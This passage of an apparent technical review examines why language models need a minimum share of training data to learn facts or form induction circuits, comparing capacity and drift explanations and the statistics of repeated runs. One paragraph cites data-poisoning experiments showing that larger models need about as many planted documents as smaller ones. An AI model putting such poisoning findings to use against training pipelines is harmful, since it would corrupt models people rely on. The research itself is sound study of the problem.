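This is why thresholds of 25% or more don't imply that real models learn no facts, even though such a share would be unrealistic for any single source of facts in a real mixture. However, the last row is a long extrapolation.

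Gu and colleagues tested the power law by measuring how often a fact had to appear before models of different sizes learned it. On logarithmic axes, the required frequency fell along a line with a slope of 1.152. The theory predicted 1.283, which is fairly close for such a simple theory. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall in existing language models also depends on both model size and how often a topic appears.

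The two main experiments fit the power law less well when compared with each other. The larger model has 410 million weights, 5.9 times as many as the smaller one's 70 million, so under the power law the frequency needed to learn each biography should be about ten times lower. But the larger model trained on four times as many biographies, so at any given share of the data each one appeared only a quarter as often. It should therefore have started to learn at a share of around 12% to 15%, but it learned almost nothing at 30%. The frequency it needed was only two to four times lower than the smaller model's.

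Some of this gap may come from treating capacity as proportional to the number of weights. The larger model may also have trained too briefly. The 20% share is above the theory's predicted threshold, so if the theory is right, the extended run that stayed near zero after 200 exposures would eventually have succeeded. Running that model for 3,000 exposures, as the researchers did with the smaller one, would be a good test.

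The power law may also help reconcile these results with the data-poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which larger models needed about as many planted documents as smaller ones, despite training on proportionally more text. If the required frequency falls as M^(−1.283) while the amount of text grows as M, the required number of documents falls only as M^(−0.283). Between 600 million and 13 billion weights, it would fall by a little more than half, which is not very far from constant. This can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues got similar results when they varied the amount of text and kept the model size fixed.

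### What happens during training

The capacity theory describes an optimal learner that has trained long enough to find the best use of its capacity. It doesn't describe how training reaches that state, so it can't predict when emergence will occur. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which also used synthetic biographies, found a plateau before models begin to learn facts about individuals, and the theory can't predict how long that plateau lasts. It also can't rule out the possibility that a low share of the data only slows the formation of the necessary circuits, without any capacity limit.

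In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) partly explain why more training might not help a small network learn rare tasks. They first trained small networks on 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others. In their setting, the value of a feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the answer the feature explains. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N most valuable ones, so it keeps a rare feature only if that feature is worth more than the least valuable common feature it would displace. This is the same comparison as in the knapsack argument. During training, the network adjusts its weights toward the rare task when a rare example appears, but hundreds of common examples move the same weights back before the next rare one arrives. Small networks kept learning the rare task and losing it again, and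 training them ten times longer did not improve their loss.

A wide network has enough capacity to finish learning the common tasks. Once it predicts those well, they produce only weak gradients and stop overwriting what it has learned about rare tasks. The researchers checked this by withholding a rare task for a number of steps and then giving the network all the missed examples in one batch. The total number of examples stayed the same, but longer gaps hurt learning, and hurt it much more in narrow networks.

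They then tried the same thing in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two invented tasks, one about the hidden order of 100 tokens and one about modular addition, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rarer, and they also succeeded on pairs they had not trained on. Again, giving a model 100 examples every 100 batches worked less well than giving it one in every batch.

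Gradient measurements also support the idea of interference. In the neurons most involved in the ordering task, Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would improve the task. In the 1-billion-weight model the two were unrelated, with an average similarity near zero and a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-weight model the average was 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text kept changing those neurons, sometimes by chance in the direction that helped the task. However, the researchers chose the neurons for their large gradients and looked at only one task.

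This account could explain why Gu and colleagues' long run failed. If web text erases what the model learns about each biography before the next exposure, the model may learn no more from 3,000 exposures than from 200. But nobody has tracked the biographies' gradients in those runs, and Huang and colleagues present their explanation as complementary to others, including limits on what a model can represent.

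### Two ways to learn facts at a low share

The threshold inequality suggests that a model can learn more facts without giving them a larger share of the training data, if each fact appears more often within that share. Gu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, on invented biographies and on real ones from Wikipedia, and both improved recall.

The first is to delete some of the facts. In the made-up case, the model learned none of the biographies at a 20% share. If the developer deletes half of them and fills the same 20% with the rest, each remaining biography appears twice as often, so a unit of capacity used on it gains 10 thousandths of a nat instead of 5. Weighted by the 20% share, the gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, which beats the 1.6 from web text, so the model now learns half of the original biographies. Deleting more would only lose facts, since the remaining ones are already above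 the threshold. In practice, it is hard to know how many to delete, because the threshold depends on the model.

The second method keeps all the facts but adds a compact version of each, with most of the ordinary wording removed. Suppose half of the biography tokens go to compact versions a third as long as the originals. The original texts then appear half as often as before, the compact ones appear one and a half times as often as the originals used to, and each fact appears twice as often overall. The drawbacks are that someone has to extract the facts correctly and the model trains on fewer natural sentences about them.

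In their experiment with junk data, Allen-Zhu and Li also put a special token at the start of every useful document, much like labeling a page with its website's name. With 100 exposures, this reduced the loss of capacity for useful facts from 20-fold to 2-fold, even though nobody had told the model which documents were useful. The share of useful tokens stayed essentially the same, so a threshold found in unmarked text may not apply when useful documents are labeled.

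### Choosing mixtures with small trial models

Developers often choose a data mixture by training small models on many candidates and using the best one for the large model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of such methods, identifies rank invariance as the assumption behind one of them, RegMix. Rank invariance means that mixtures rank in much the same order at both model sizes. A threshold share can break this assumption. In the made-up case, a trial model with 100 units of capacity gives up 5% of its web text for biographies and learns nothing from them. The trial would favor dropping the biographies, even though a model with 1,000 units would have learned all of them.

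Some evidence suggests that the best mixture does shift in this way. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best share of knowledge data grows with model size, while the best shares of math and code shrink. This is consistent with the falling threshold. A larger model needs a smaller share to learn any given set of facts, but it can also make use of many more facts, so it benefits from a mixture with more knowledge data.

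Small models may still rank most mixtures well by average loss. *Olmix* (2026) compared how trial models and 1-billion-weight models ranked the same mixtures by this measure. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for trial models with at least 15 million weights, but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. However, a set of rare facts barely affects the average loss, so a trial model could rank the mixtures almost perfectly and still fail to show a threshold for the facts that a developer cares about.

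The learning rate used in a small trial can also change its result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights on two versions of the same dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, reversed which version did better. Across 23 datasets, a very low learning rate made the small model's ranking of the datasets agree much better with that of a carefully tuned 1-billion-weight model, with a correlation above 0.95. Their proof of why this works applies to simplified networks that are wide enough to fit the data almost perfectly. Capacity hardly limits such networks, so the proof does not cover thresholds caused by limited capacity.

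Dai and Zheng fit their capacity model to small runs and use it to calculate how the best mixture should change with model size. The mixtures they predicted for larger models did well. For facts, a developer could similarly find the threshold at several small model sizes and extrapolate to larger ones, provided that the trial runs are long enough to tell a threshold from a delay.

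## Testing for a minimum share of data: forming attention circuits

Facts use up a model's capacity, so limited capacity is a natural explanation for the threshold that Gu and colleagues found. But *The Kinetics of Training* also reports a threshold share for copying a repeated sequence, which takes as few as two attention heads. Dong attributes this threshold to competing rates. Training on copying data builds the circuit, training on the other data breaks it down, and below some share of copying data the circuit always breaks down faster than it forms. If so, a model can fail to learn a skill even when it has ample capacity for it.

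This evidence comes from one author, and nearly all of it concerns one ability. Dong mostly continued training public Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights, using far less text per step than in their original training, and many conditions had only two to six runs. Two other abilities were unsuitable for the test. Indirect object identification never appeared in these runs, and the models could learn from plain text alone which numbers are greater than a given one, so Dong couldn't withhold that ability.

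### The threshold for copying

In these experiments, a share c of each batch was passages that repeat a sequence of tokens, and the rest was plain text. Dong counted the circuit as formed once the best head put at least half of its attention where an induction head should.

In the model with 70 million weights, none of 12 runs formed the circuit when the share of copying data was 0.26 or lower, while 4 of 5 did at 0.28. Larger shares made it form sooner, after about 1,400 steps at 0.30 and about 470 at 0.50. Dong also switched the data at a chosen step, raising the share past the threshold. The circuit formed after the switch in all 10 of these runs, and it never formed without the switch. The same thing happened in two runs that started from random weights, where the copying score stayed at 0.02 to 0.03 for 16,000 steps on plain text and the circuit formed about 700 steps after the switch.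 These runs are good evidence that the change in data caused the circuit to form.

It is harder to say whether there is a true threshold. A wait proportional to c^(−2.1), which is finite at every share, fits the waits at 0.30 and 0.50. But that curve makes the wait only 17% longer at 0.26 than at 0.28, so it could explain the drop from four successes in five runs to none in twelve only if the runs happened to end between those two waits. Dong's formula makes the wait proportional to (c − c₀)^(−0.62), which becomes infinite at the threshold share c₀. With c₀ = 0.26, the wait at 0.30 should be three times the wait at 0.50, which matches the observed waits.

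Larger batches did not make the circuit form below the threshold. At a share of 0.20, no run formed the circuit at any of four batch sizes, and at 0.35 and above every run did. A batch of 64 sequences at a share of 0.20 contains about 13 sequences' worth of copying data, while a batch of 8 at 0.35 contains about 3, so the amount of copying data per step can't determine whether the circuit forms. This is hard to reconcile with *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which describes induction heads as the result of steady accumulation up to a critical number of training tokens.

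However, the batch test is weaker evidence than it looks that the circuit would never form. Where the circuit did form, the number of steps needed fell as the batch size to the power −0.33, close to the −0.37 that Aoyama and colleagues found. An eightfold batch therefore only halves the number of steps needed, which makes it roughly equivalent to training twice as long. By comparison, Gu and colleagues trained one of their failed models 16 times as long. The batch result also doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because the best use of a limited capacity depends on the shares of data in the mixture, not on batch size.

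The size of the benefit from copying helps to distinguish them. Suppose half of the tokens in the copying passages repeat earlier random tokens. A model that can't copy has a loss of about 10.8 nats on each of these tokens, while a model that copies well has almost none. At a share of 0.20, forming the circuit would lower the average loss by about 0.2 × 0.5 × 10.8 = 1.1 nats. Two heads are very unlikely to lower the loss on plain text by that much, so an ideal learner with limited capacity would form the circuit at a far lower share. Pythia's original training supports this, since the same models form induction heads on the Pile without any added copying passages. Capacity allocation, in the form Gu and colleagues proposed for facts, probably didn't stop Dong's models from forming the circuit.

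Pythia's original training is also hard to reconcile with Dong's results. Aoyama and colleagues saw induction heads emerge on ordinary web text after about 3,200 steps, with only 16 passages per batch, whereas Dong's models failed on plain text for 16,000 steps. Dong says that only the structure of Dong's results, not the numbers, should carry over to normal pretraining. But if batch size makes no difference below the threshold, small batches can't explain the failure. Passage length or the kind of plain text might, since both affect how much natural repetition a model sees.

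The threshold fell with model size, from 0.27 at 70 million weights to 0.20 at 160 million and about 0.17 at 410 million. Dong fits this with c₀ ≈ 0.26 × (N/70 million)^(−0.26), where N is the number of weights, so the threshold would halve with every 14-fold increase in size. The fit rests on three points, and Dong presents it as a trend rather than a law. The decline is much shallower than the one the capacity theory predicts for facts, which would put the threshold at about 0.11 at 160 million weights and 0.04 at 410 million. Gu and colleagues measured a slope close to the predicted one for biographies, so the mismatch here is some evidence against extending their theory to copying. It doesn't confirm Dong's account, which predicts no particular slope.

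### How two opposing processes create a threshold

Dong describes the circuit with a single number, φ, which is 0 when the circuit is absent and 1 when it is complete. It is the product of the amounts of attention that the circuit's K parts give to the positions they need. Up to notation, the average change in φ during training is

dφ/dt = c·G(φ) − (1 − c)·k·φ.

The first term is the speed at which the target data, with share c, build the circuit. The second is the speed at which the other data pull it apart, and k is a constant that measures the strength of that pull. The two terms behave differently for the following reasons:

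1. Each head has a fixed total of attention to divide among positions. Other text rewards attention to other positions, and it draws attention away from the needed position in proportion to how much is there. This makes the second term proportional to φ.
2. The target data strengthen each part only to the extent that the others are already in place. For K equal parts, G is therefore proportional to φ^(2−1/K) when φ is small, or φ^1.5 for a circuit with two parts. If φ falls to a quarter of its value, the pull also falls to a quarter, but the building speed falls to an eighth.
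3. A complete circuit predicts the target data correctly, so there is no error left to learn from and G returns to zero at φ = 1.

The circuit grows when the first term is larger than the second. Dividing both by cφ turns this condition into

G(φ)/φ > k·(1 − c)/c.

The right side doesn't depend on φ, so on a graph it is a horizontal line, and raising the share lowers the whole line. The stars in the graph below show G/φ for the made-up function G = φ^1.5 × (1 − φ), with k = 0.14.

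```
G/φ
0.56 |-----------------------------------------  share 20%
     |
     |
0.38 |----------*-*-*-*------------------------  share 26.7%
     |      * *         * * *
     |    *                   * *
0.26 |---o------------------------o------------  share 35%
     |  *                           * *
     |                                  *
     |                                    *
     |                                      *
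   0 |*---------------------------------------*
      0                  0.5                  1
               completeness of the circuit, φ
```

At a share of 20%, the line is above the whole curve, so the pull is stronger at every stage and any partial circuit shrinks to nothing. At 26.7%, the line touches the top of the curve. At 35%, it crosses the curve twice, at φ = 0.08 and φ = 0.69. The circuit grows between the crossings and shrinks above the upper one, so the upper crossing is a stable state in which a nearly complete circuit can persist. Because that state does not exist below 26.7%, a gradual increase in the share can produce a sudden change in the outcome.

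Even when the share is above the threshold, a circuit that starts below the lower crossing tends to shrink unless random variation between batches carries it past the crossing. The crossing is at 0.08 when the share is 35% and at 0.02 when it is 50%, which would explain why Dong's circuits formed faster at higher shares.

If m is the highest point of the curve, the threshold satisfies

c₀/(1 − c₀) = k/m.

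The capacity theory of Gu and colleagues has a threshold of the same form as Dong's equation. In both, the ratio of target data to other data, c/(1 − c), must exceed the ratio of the other data's effect to the target data's effect. The effect is the reduction in loss for a fully trained model in the capacity theory, and the force on an unfinished circuit in Dong's equation. Because both theories predict a threshold share that depends on the rest of the mixture, observing the threshold or that dependence is weak evidence for either theory over the other.

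Dong derives the first two properties in a simplified model where each head attends to fixed positions and the network always has access to the task's identity. Nobody has derived them for a real transformer. Many other processes would also produce this kind of threshold, as long as growth speeds up with size and decay is proportional to size.

Feedback between the parts makes the threshold sharp. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which a model learns separate patterns that don't depend on each other. Each exposure strengthens a pattern, and every step weakens it slightly. If R is the ratio of strengthening to forgetting, the equations imply that the average strength settles at R/(1 + R) of its full value, or 9% for R = 0.1, 50% for R = 1 and 91% for R = 10. Rare patterns stay weak however long training lasts, but without feedback between patterns, their strength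 rises gradually with the share of data instead of jumping at a sharp threshold.

### What fills the rest of the mixture

In the drift equation, the threshold exists only if the other data keep pulling. Dong tested this in small transformers, using the version of sparse parity that has no shortcut. The target task stayed the same, and only the filler changed:

| Filler | Effect of a lower target share on the wait | Threshold |
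|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | None over an eightfold range | No |
| One copying skill, which the model learned in about 100 steps | Halving the share lengthened the wait by about 16% | No |
| 24 copying skills, more than the heads in a layer | Halving the share lengthened the wait by about 46% at first and more than tripled it at low shares | Yes |

In Dong's explanation, random tokens don't pull the attention heads in any direction because they contain nothing to learn. They make the average gradient on the target task smaller, but the training software rescales updates to compensate. The single copying skill stops pulling on the heads once the model has learned it. At intermediate shares, it even made the target circuit form faster than training on the target task alone, apparently because the head it produced was a useful starting point. Only the 24 skills always left the model something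 to learn, so they kept pulling on the heads.

Dong concludes that the threshold depends on the target's share of the gradient, measured against data the model never finishes learning, rather than its share of the tokens. If so, the 27% threshold is specific to copying passages mixed into one particular text. The same percentage could be more than enough in a mixture with easy filler and too little in one with more demanding text. This may also help explain why the junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment delayed the learning of facts but did not prevent it, although their junk and their task were both quite different.

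A shortage of capacity would produce the same three results, so the filler experiment doesn't show that speed is the cause. Random tokens give a model nothing to store, and one copying skill needs about one head. Twenty-four skills need more heads than a layer has, so the only filler that produced a threshold was also the only one likely to use up the model's capacity. To separate the two explanations, Dong would have needed a filler that keeps changing the weights of a model that still has unused heads.

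### Lowering the share after the circuit has formed

In the same toy task, Dong let the circuit form at a share of 25%, lowered the share, and trained for another 30,000 steps:

| Share after the change | Runs in which the circuit survived |
|---|---|
| 25% (unchanged) | 8 of 8 |
| 6% | 8 of 8 |
| 2% | 8 of 8 |
| 0.5% | 5 of 8 |
| 0.1% | 2 of 8 |
| 0% | 0 of 8 |

With no target data, performance fell to chance within 200 steps. Runs that kept the original share of target data also kept the circuit, so the lower share caused the losses rather than the extra training.

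New circuits formed unreliably at about the same share. At 0.5%, some runs formed the circuit after 3,800 to 6,900 steps and others only after 83,000 to 159,000. One formed it and then lost it, and one had not formed it after 200,000 steps. Stopping at 50,000 steps would have made several of the late successes look like failures. Dong therefore predicts, though nobody has tested it, that very long runs of the Pythia models below their threshold would show circuits that appear briefly and dissolve, rather than no circuits.

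The drift equation predicts that circuits dissolve below the threshold, but capacity allocation and simple forgetting also predict a loss. Under capacity allocation, a model that keeps training should reuse capacity for something else once the target data become too rare to justify it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) links whether a learned rule survives pretraining to how often the data support it and to the amount of data relative to model size. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes an ability that disappeared even though the data never changed.

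Huang and colleagues' result is more informative because they kept the average share constant. When the examples of a rare task came in occasional large batches, small networks briefly picked up the task after each batch and lost it before the next, while larger ones kept more of it and built on it. An optimum that depends only on the average mixture can't explain why the spacing matters. But the effect was much stronger in small networks, so capacity probably affects how quickly other data erase what a model has learned, and speed and capacity may not be fully separate causes.

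### When the data arrive late

The results that differ most from an ideal division of capacity concern data that arrive late. Dong trained the 70-million-weight model on plain text for various lengths of time and then added the copying passages:

| Steps on plain text first | Further steps until the circuit formed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | did not form in 4,400 steps |

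The delay first doubled, then barely changed, and in the last case the circuit apparently never formed. Dong puts the deadline at about 3,200 steps for this model. For the models with 160 million and 410 million weights, Dong gives only lower bounds of 6,000 and 8,000 steps.

Validation loss did not show that the model was losing the ability to learn copying. It fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63 during that time. A loss of 1.63 is a perplexity of about 5, which is unusually low for such a small model, so the plain text was probably much easier to predict than ordinary web pages. Long training on narrow text may make a model's attention heads harder to repurpose than training on a broad mixture would.

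What an ideal learner stores depends on the mixture, not the order of the data. In these runs, the same model trained on the same mixture gave different results depending on its earlier training. This is the best evidence in Dong's work that the path of training matters. However, the capacity theory describes a model that has trained for long enough, and 4,400 steps may be too few.

A large enough share could still make the circuit form in a model past its deadline. The circuit formed in neither of two runs at shares of 0.60 to 0.69, in two of three at 0.71, and in both runs at 0.72 or more. Dong also reports that doubling the share failed in all three attempts. These results are compatible only if the doubled share stayed below about 0.71, or if those models had trained on plain text for longer.

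Dong attributes the delay to the model running out of uncommitted heads. During the wait, the heads' attention became more concentrated on particular positions, and this concentration correlated strongly with the growing delay (0.93). To test whether the concentration caused the delay, Dong reset some of the weights to random values and added the copying data again. A head's query and key weights determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output weights determine what it passes on.

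| Weights reset | Runs that then formed the circuit |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

All these runs started from the same kind of over-trained model, so the contrast is strong evidence that the old attention patterns were the obstacle. Adding untrained heads also worked, but only when Dong added them to both layers that the circuit uses. About 15% of the added pairs formed the circuit.

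A shortage of uncommitted heads is a shortage of capacity, but a different kind from the one Gu and colleagues describe. Their ideal learner would free a head whenever there was a better use for it. Dong's models seem unable to do this unless the new data are very common or someone resets the head. The late-data results are therefore evidence against the idea that models divide their capacity ideally, but they don't test the drift equation directly, because any process that makes heads slow to change could produce them.

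Dong proves that a simplified model has a deadline for learning the target task, but the matching toy experiment showed only a delay. After 40,000 steps on other skills, five of six runs still learned the task without any reset, in a median of 4,500 steps. Resetting the query and key weights cut the median to 1,050 steps, while resetting the value and output weights raised it to 7,900. Dong had also assumed that each free head has the same chance of becoming committed at every step. Under that assumption, almost none of the 32 heads should have been free after 16,000 steps, but about five were. Dong withdrew the assumption, along with a formula for how the deadline depends on the number of heads.

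Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found a milder form of the problem in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. The larger models got better at it before they declined, and the one with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens.

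Larger models therefore stayed able to learn for longer in both sets of experiments, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found that some attention heads had collapsed. But they did not identify a single cause, and their models learned more slowly rather than failing to learn at all. A hard deadline within a few thousand steps also seems atypical, since Baherwani and colleagues found that, during their original training, the Pythia models acquired number copying long after the early induction window.

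### Thresholds without a shortage of capacity

In other small models, differences in learning speed alone can create a sharp threshold in the data. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a one-layer transformer sequences of 100 items, each with one of two labels, followed by a repeat of one item without its label. The items came from a fixed set of K, so the model could predict the missing label either by memorizing every item's label or by looking it up in the sequence. It memorized when K was well below about 10,000 and learned to look up the label when K was well above that.

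The researchers found that the part of the network that memorizes could handle at least 50,000 labels, so running out of room at 10,000 does not explain the result. The outcome depended on whether memorization finished before the lookup circuit formed. The lookup circuit learns only from errors that memorization has not yet removed, so if memorization finishes first, the circuit never forms.

This gives a test of whether capacity or speed is the limit, based on the sum of the errors that remain at each step when the network only memorizes. If the sum is finite, the network has enough capacity, and the lookup circuit forms only if it needs a smaller sum than that. If the sum grows without limit, the network can never memorize everything, so capacity is the limit. Nguyen and Reddy found finite sums, which grew as K^0.7. The lookup circuit needs a sum proportional to the sequence length, so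 the threshold for K should grow as the length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41.

Gibson and colleagues showed that learning speed and capacity can each set a threshold in the same network. The lower threshold was about 94 random processes in the training data. It roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the general rule without changing the architecture, and it rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each process. The upper threshold, at about 7,000 processes, seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the network, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves memorized processes lowered this threshold by a factor of ten.

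In these races, memorization prevents the lookup circuit from forming by removing the errors it would learn from. The process Dong proposes is different, because plain text doesn't teach a model which random tokens come next and so can't remove the errors on Dong's copying passages. The two small-model studies therefore show that a sharp threshold need not come from limited capacity, but they do not confirm the drift equation.

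Dai and Zheng's capacity-based theory also accounts for training time, by adding a term to each domain's loss that shrinks as the model trains on more examples from that domain. A low share of the data therefore delays learning even when the model has enough capacity, so a delay alone does not rule out their theory.

### Experiments that could decide between them

One useful experiment would train 70-million-weight models at a share of 0.30, let the circuit form in only half of the runs, and then train both groups for a long time at the same shares, between 0.15 and 0.30. If capacity alone determines the outcome, both groups should eventually end up the same at every share. If there is a range where existing circuits survive but new ones don't form, the history of training matters. The drift equation allows such a range just above its threshold, where a circuit can persist but has difficulty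 forming. Dong tested both directions in toy runs and found similar limits, but the shares were so widely spaced that the runs could have missed a narrow range.

The same design would work for facts. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million weights on data that was 40% biographies, and it recalled about 80% of them. If its training continued with a share of 20%, the capacity theory would predict that it would end with the same recall as a model trained at 20% from the beginning.

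An experimenter could also change the speed of learning, as Gibson and colleagues did, but slowing all learning in the copying heads would not separate Dong's explanation from capacity allocation. Both terms of Dong's equation would shrink by the same factor, leaving the threshold where it is, and capacity allocation also predicts no change. The result could still reveal a race between circuits. To separate the other two explanations, the experimenter should slow only the updates that the copying passages make to those heads. The threshold should then rise if Dong is right, but it should not move if capacity sets it, because the lowest loss the model could reach would be unchanged. The slowdown would have to apply to the updates themselves, since the training software rescales gradients and could cancel a change made before that step.

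Repeating the toy experiment with 24 copying skills in models with 8, 16, 32 and 64 heads per layer could test whether a shortage of heads causes the threshold. If the threshold vanished once heads clearly outnumbered skills, a shortage would be the likely cause. A better filler could use one skill but change its rule every few hundred steps, so that the model never finished learning it and never needed many heads at once. A threshold with that filler, in a model with many spare heads, would be good evidence for Dong's explanation.

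Dong's claim about the share of the gradient also needs a direct test in ordinary text. *Patterning* (2026) changes how much individual tokens count during training, removing strongly repetitive patterns in one condition and giving them two or four times their normal weight in others. An experimenter could use this method to vary only how strongly repeated tokens affect the weights, while keeping the text fixed. If the circuit appears at the same weighted share in several texts, the threshold depends on the gradient. If the threshold still differs between texts after weighting, Dong's definition leaves out something else about the data.

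## Repeating runs to separate chance from cause

Experiments on threshold shares count how many runs acquire an ability at each share, and with few runs, chance alone can produce an apparent threshold. If half of all runs succeed regardless of the share, an experimenter who trains one model at a low share and one at a high share has a one in four chance of seeing only the high-share model succeed.

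Chance can decide the outcome even when the seed stays the same. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights to give the last digit of a sum, and counted a run as a success if accuracy on unseen sums reached 70%. The order in which a computer adds numbers slightly affects rounding, and that order depends on how many processor threads share the work. Switching from one thread to four changed the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs, although each pair had the same seed, data and starting weights. There were 28 gains and 21 losses, so total successes rose only from 74 to 81. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. Any one of those 49 pairs, seen alone, would have suggested that the number of threads matters. Ootani's first results had also suggested that a graphics processor suppresses generalization, with a success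 rate of 45% against 95% on an ordinary processor, but over 100 paired seeds the two had 85 and 86 successes.

### Two clusters of outcomes

The most thorough study of this problem is by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first posted in February 2025 and later accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained many copies of the same model with different seeds, on four tasks:

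- In the counting task, the model gets two numbers and writes out every number from one to the other. There were 250 seeds per model size, and the test sequences were longer than those in training.
- In the addition task, the model adds numbers longer than those in training. There were 200 seeds per size.
- In the question task, the model turns a statement into a question by moving a verb to the front. There were 80 seeds per setting.
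- In the exam task, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights trained on mixtures with different shares of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The larger model started with a randomized last layer and had 20 seeds per mixture.

In many settings the runs fell into two clusters, one that had the ability and one that didn't, with few in between. The question task shows this most clearly, and it also tests the effect of the data mixture. The training questions could be formed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, but only the second rule is correct for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The researchers also trained the models to copy plain statements, and varied the share of these with a nested structure, which is a clue to the correct rule.

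Average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules jumped from near zero to about 80% when the share of nested statements reached 10%. But at that share, some runs scored about 0% and others 80% to 100%. A larger share made the model more likely to learn the correct rule, but with some seeds it learned the wrong one even when all the copied statements were nested.

Model size had a similar effect. With 90% nested statements, three-layer models clustered around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and a few scored 0%, so each had settled on one rule.

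A harsh scoring rule can't explain these clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues scored models by the loss or by the probability of the least likely correct token. On the exam task, scoring by loss also separated clusters of weak models that accuracy had merged. Ordinary training loss, by contrast, had a smooth distribution with a single peak across 80 seeds.

The odds of success don't always change smoothly or in the expected direction. One-layer models failed on the long counting sequences with every seed, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. The split into two clusters can appear abruptly at some minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeed. Widening the four-layer counting models first lowered their average score and later raised it. Successful runs kept improving as width increased, but their number fell and then rose.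 With one run per width, a researcher could easily have concluded that widening the models damages the ability itself.

A single run can still acquire an ability abruptly, for example at step 20,000, even if the probability that such a run succeeds changes gradually with model size or the share of relevant data in the mixture.

### How gradual odds look like a jump

Suppose the probability that a run succeeds rises evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 over four model sizes, and each run scores 100% for success and 0% for failure.

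| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Mean of many runs | 30% | 43% | 57% | 70% |
| Median of many runs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One run per size, first example | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One run per size, second example | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The mean tracks the probability of success, but the median jumps from 0% to 100% between the second and third sizes, because that is where successes become the majority. With one run per size, there is about a 40% chance of a clean jump, in which every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The jump can fall in any of the three gaps between sizes. About half the time, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, and in the remaining 10% all four runs end the same way. If researchers mainly publish the clean jumps, readers will see thresholds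 at sizes where nothing special happens.

Among their own runs, Zhao and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with model size for some seeds and suddenly for others. They ranked seeds by steadiness and suddenness, using two measures that divide the total rise by a typical change between neighboring sizes. The measure of suddenness divides by the median change, so it is large when one leap accounts for nearly all of the rise and the median change is tiny. Calling each curve "one seed" is a little misleading, because the same number generates different starting weights for each width. The curve is closer to a fresh draw at every size.

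The arithmetic is the same if the columns are shares of relevant data instead of model sizes, so a claim about a threshold share should be based on the probability of success at each share. A rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between neighboring shares counts as a threshold, but a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 over a wide range does not, even though the median across runs jumps.

### What a handful of runs can rule out

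In Dong's experiments on copying, described in *The Kinetics of Training*, 0 of 12 runs formed the circuit at shares up to 0.26, and 4 of 5 did at 0.28. If the true success rate is p, the chance that twelve independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^12. This drops to 5% when p is 0.22, so at one-sided 95% confidence the twelve failures rule out a true rate above about 22%. They don't show that the rate is zero. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

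| Runs, all failures | True success rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 3 | above 63% |
| 5 | above 45% |
| 12 | above 22% |
| 59 | above 5% |

Three runs per condition is common in this literature, but three failures are therefore only weak evidence that a condition can't succeed. In one of Ootani's harder tasks, none of the three pilot runs succeeded, but three of ten later runs did. This isn't surprising, because with a true success rate of 30%, three runs will all fail about a third of the time.

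Fisher's exact test tests whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Four of Dong's 17 runs succeeded, all of them among the five runs at a share of 0.28. If the share made no difference, any four of the 17 runs would have been equally likely to be the successes, and there are 2,380 possible sets of four. Only 5 of those sets fall entirely within the five runs at 0.28, so p is 5/2,380, or about 0.002.

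That is strong evidence that the share matters, but weaker evidence about where the threshold lies, because the twelve failures pool several shares. If only three of them were at 0.26, comparing 0.26 with 0.28 alone would give 0 successes in 3 runs against 4 in 5, with a p-value of 0.07. The test also assumes that the experimenter chose the dividing line beforehand. Drawing it where the successes begin, after seeing the results, makes the p-value too small. And if the runs all continued from the same saved Pythia model, they repeat only the later training, so another starting model might have a different threshold.

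Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. Ootani estimates that a success rate measured from ten seeds is uncertain by 15 to 30 percentage points either way. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which audits a reinforcement learning experiment, calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in the fraction of seeds that acquire a task takes 93 seeds, and that a 5-point difference takes 369. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of seeds because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

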